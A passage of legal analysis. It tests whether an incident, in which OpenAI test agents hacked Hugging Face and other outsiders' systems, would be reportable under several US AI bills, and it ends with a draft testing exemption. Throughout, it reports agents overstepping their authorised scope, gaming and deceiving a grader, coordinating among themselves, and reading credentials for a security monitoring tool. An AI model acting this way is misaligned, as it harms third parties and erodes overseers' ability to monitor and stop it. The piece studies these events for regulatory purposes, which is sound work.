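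Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state must publish anonymised, combined figures each year, starting in 2027.

On a strict reading, the Kill Switch Act excludes a model that its developer runs only in-house, as OpenAI ran the research model behind about 95% of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, is commercially available, and one agent using it ran commands on a Hugging Face server while others read private data. The Secretary of Homeland Security could therefore have had authority over GPT-5.6 Sol but not over the research model.

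### What "loss of control" means

In one sense, OpenAI lost control of its agents for eleven days from 8 July, because it didn't know what they were doing, just as a driver who falls asleep loses control of a car with working brakes. But it began stopping the tests within six hours of the alert on 19 July. A company could argue that it keeps control as long as it can stop its system, even if it doesn't know that it should.

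SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the phrase without defining it, which leaves both readings open. The choice between them makes no difference under California's SB 53 when nobody is hurt, but it could determine whether a developer has to report under the FRONTIER Act, a bill with no injury condition. The reading that covers the sleeping driver is better, because a regulator most needs to hear about agents that their own developer failed to notice.

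The U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, has the broadest definition, which would cover most ordinary software faults in an AI system. A system has to meet only one of seven alternatives. One is that it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", so a translation program that must keep its answers under 100 words but writes 110 would qualify. A recipe assistant that answers a question about tax would also qualify, because it operates beyond its intended scope.

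The last alternative is a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". Lawyers could argue that "otherwise" means the first six must also involve unpredictable and harmful behaviour. That reading would exclude the translation program, but it could also exclude the Hugging Face attack, because harming a few companies is not the same as harming humanity. The drafters probably meant each alternative to stand alone. Either way, the definition only guides what a federal programme tests for, so this bill would not have required OpenAI to report the incident, even though it covers it most clearly.

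The early version of New York's RAISE Act referred to a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" rather than to "loss of control". The behavior also had to increase the risk of critical harm, so an assistant that corrected a spelling mistake unasked would not be covered. At first sight, the attack on Hugging Face fits the quoted words well, because no person requested it.

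However, many agents were following requests from other agents. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and Wijk and colleagues note that the recipients may have taken these as instructions. If another agent can count as a "user", a company could argue that only the agents that started the attack acted without a request. The drafter should have written "a person entitled to instruct it" instead of "user".

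### A goal that nobody intended

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would count an event as a loss-of-control scenario only if the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". This excludes the translation program, whose goal is still to translate. It also makes the dispute about the agents' motive legally important.

If the models' goal was to pass ExploitGym, OpenAI had given them that goal, and only the means were forbidden. OpenAI's technical report tends to describe the attack this way, as a "byproduct" of attempts to solve the tests. If their goal was to deceive the grader, nobody had intended them to have that goal. The same records support both descriptions, because deceiving the grader was a way to pass.

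Wijk and colleagues found better evidence of an unintended goal in how the agents treated one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents. One wrote in its reasoning that the information it was about to collect would help its peers but not itself, and called this altruistic. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when given a tool for it, but these agents were supposed to work alone.

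Under a functional definition, intent would depend on whether an agent would still have attacked Hugging Face if it had been certain of a passing grade. Testing that requires rerunning the research model, which the investigators couldn't do because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so a court might still be able to order the test.

The definition would work better if it were based on what the operator had permitted rather than on the agents' goal. The instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one target, and agents repeatedly recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. An engineer can compare the instructions with the agents' commands on the first day, without deciding what the agents were trying to achieve.

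### How much harm should be necessary?

SB 53 makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Kill Switch Act sets a threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage for unintended conduct, but no threshold for its other three kinds of incident. The early New York bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but it made some incidents reportable even if they only increased the risk of such harm.

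Harm thresholds are a poor way to choose which break-ins to report, because stealing passwords and code rarely injures anyone. The agents in this incident could have caused injuries if the answers they were looking for had been on a hospital's servers. Harm thresholds do spare regulators from reports of trivial events, and deaths are easy to count.

Measuring damage in dollars raises a different problem because the Kill Switch Act doesn't specify whose losses count. After the incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, so if a developer's own losses count, retiring the model could by itself take an incident over the threshold. A company that withdrew its model as a precaution would then have to report the incident, while one that kept using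 it might not. Counting only outsiders' losses would avoid this.

### Does the exemption end when the agents get out?

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident, because it applies only to incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and this one began in a structured test. Its sponsors still cited the incident as an example when they introduced the bill, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The draft on Representative Ted Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain why the wording fits it poorly.

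The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method to find an AI system's weaknesses. Agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers were no longer in a controlled environment, so their actions there didn't meet this definition.

That leaves "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. A company would argue that the word "other" must refer to tests that don't meet all the conditions for red-teaming, including the controlled environment. The agents were still working on their assigned tests when they attacked, so on this reading everything they did was exempt.

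The government would have two good replies. First, courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific one before it, so "other structured testing" should mean something similar to red-teaming. Second, the exemption applies to every kind of incident on the list, including conduct that kills ten people. If it still applied after the agents left the test environment, a fatal accident that started in a test would never be a covered incident, however far it spread. Congress is unlikely to want that result, and the better reading is that the exemption ends at the edge of the controlled environment, though the statute should make this clear to companies.

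Under the company's reading, whether similar conduct is reportable would also depend on the kind of run. OpenAI describes the May run, in which agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts, only as a "research workload". If that was training, the exemption wouldn't obviously apply, so the small intrusion in May might be reportable even though the large one in July was not.

SB 53 has a narrower exemption, which covers only deception of the developer in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to get agents to hack a particular target, not to deceive the company running the test, so the exemption probably wouldn't have protected OpenAI. This limit makes sense because a developer learns little from deception it deliberately provoked, but deception that appears in a test of something else gives it new information.

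California's wording still has two weaknesses. Its exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception doesn't clearly stop applying when the effects spread outside the test. If a developer invited a model to deceive its monitors, and the model did so by breaking into another company's server, the deception would still have occurred in such an evaluation. The exception also fits exploratory testing poorly, because testers who don't yet know what they are looking for haven't designed the test to elicit any particular behavior.

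### Why tests need some protection

Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack their assigned targets. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and if developers had to report every successful attack on an assigned target, a regulator would learn almost nothing from the reports. A developer that feared a shutdown order would also have a reason to run fewer or easier tests, and the abilities those tests missed would first appear when customers used the model.

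The same concern applies to outside investigations. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their judgments in drafting it, but they stand by their conclusions.

But some of the greatest danger arises during testing. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A test of maximum ability deliberately omits these safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the hacks Anthropic and Meta have admitted also happened during pre-release testing. A broad exemption for testing could therefore exclude the incidents involving all three companies.

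### A draft exemption

The exemption should protect the test itself and end when outsiders are affected:

1. Behaviour during training or testing is exempt from reporting while it affects only computers, accounts and data that belong to the developer, or to someone who has specifically agreed to take part.
2. The exemption ends when the system, without permission, enters, changes or uses anything that belongs to anyone else. Finding a password in public does not count as permission.
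3. The developer must then report the event and the steps that led to it, whether or not anyone was hurt, and must warn the people affected as soon as it can identify them.
4. If the system gets past a control meant to confine it but affects no outsider, the developer must include the event in its next quarterly report.
5. The developer must report at once if the system gains access that would let it weaken monitoring or shutdown outside the test.

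An agent that hacks its assigned target stays exempt no matter how many times it succeeds. The takeover of the package server in June would go into the quarterly report. The break-in at Modal's customer on 9 July would end the exemption, two days before the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The fifth paragraph would probably require an immediate report of this, even though the credentials belonged to OpenAI.

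The use of other people's accounts on 26 May, more than six weeks before the main break-in, would also have been reportable. The duty to report it would have begun only when OpenAI had reason to believe it had happened. An internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet at about that time, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the team knew about the accounts.

An official who read such a report in June probably wouldn't have prevented the attack in July. A more likely benefit is that somebody senior at OpenAI would have had to read the report before sending it. The company says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was.

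The second paragraph would require reports of some minor events, such as one agent logging in once with a stranger's password. Ordinary use of a public website would not count, since its owner permits that, but people would argue over agents that ignore a site's terms of use. The draft also leaves out failed attempts on outsiders' systems. OpenAI mentions various such attempts but doesn't say how many there were, and a regulator would probably want at least a count in the quarterly report.
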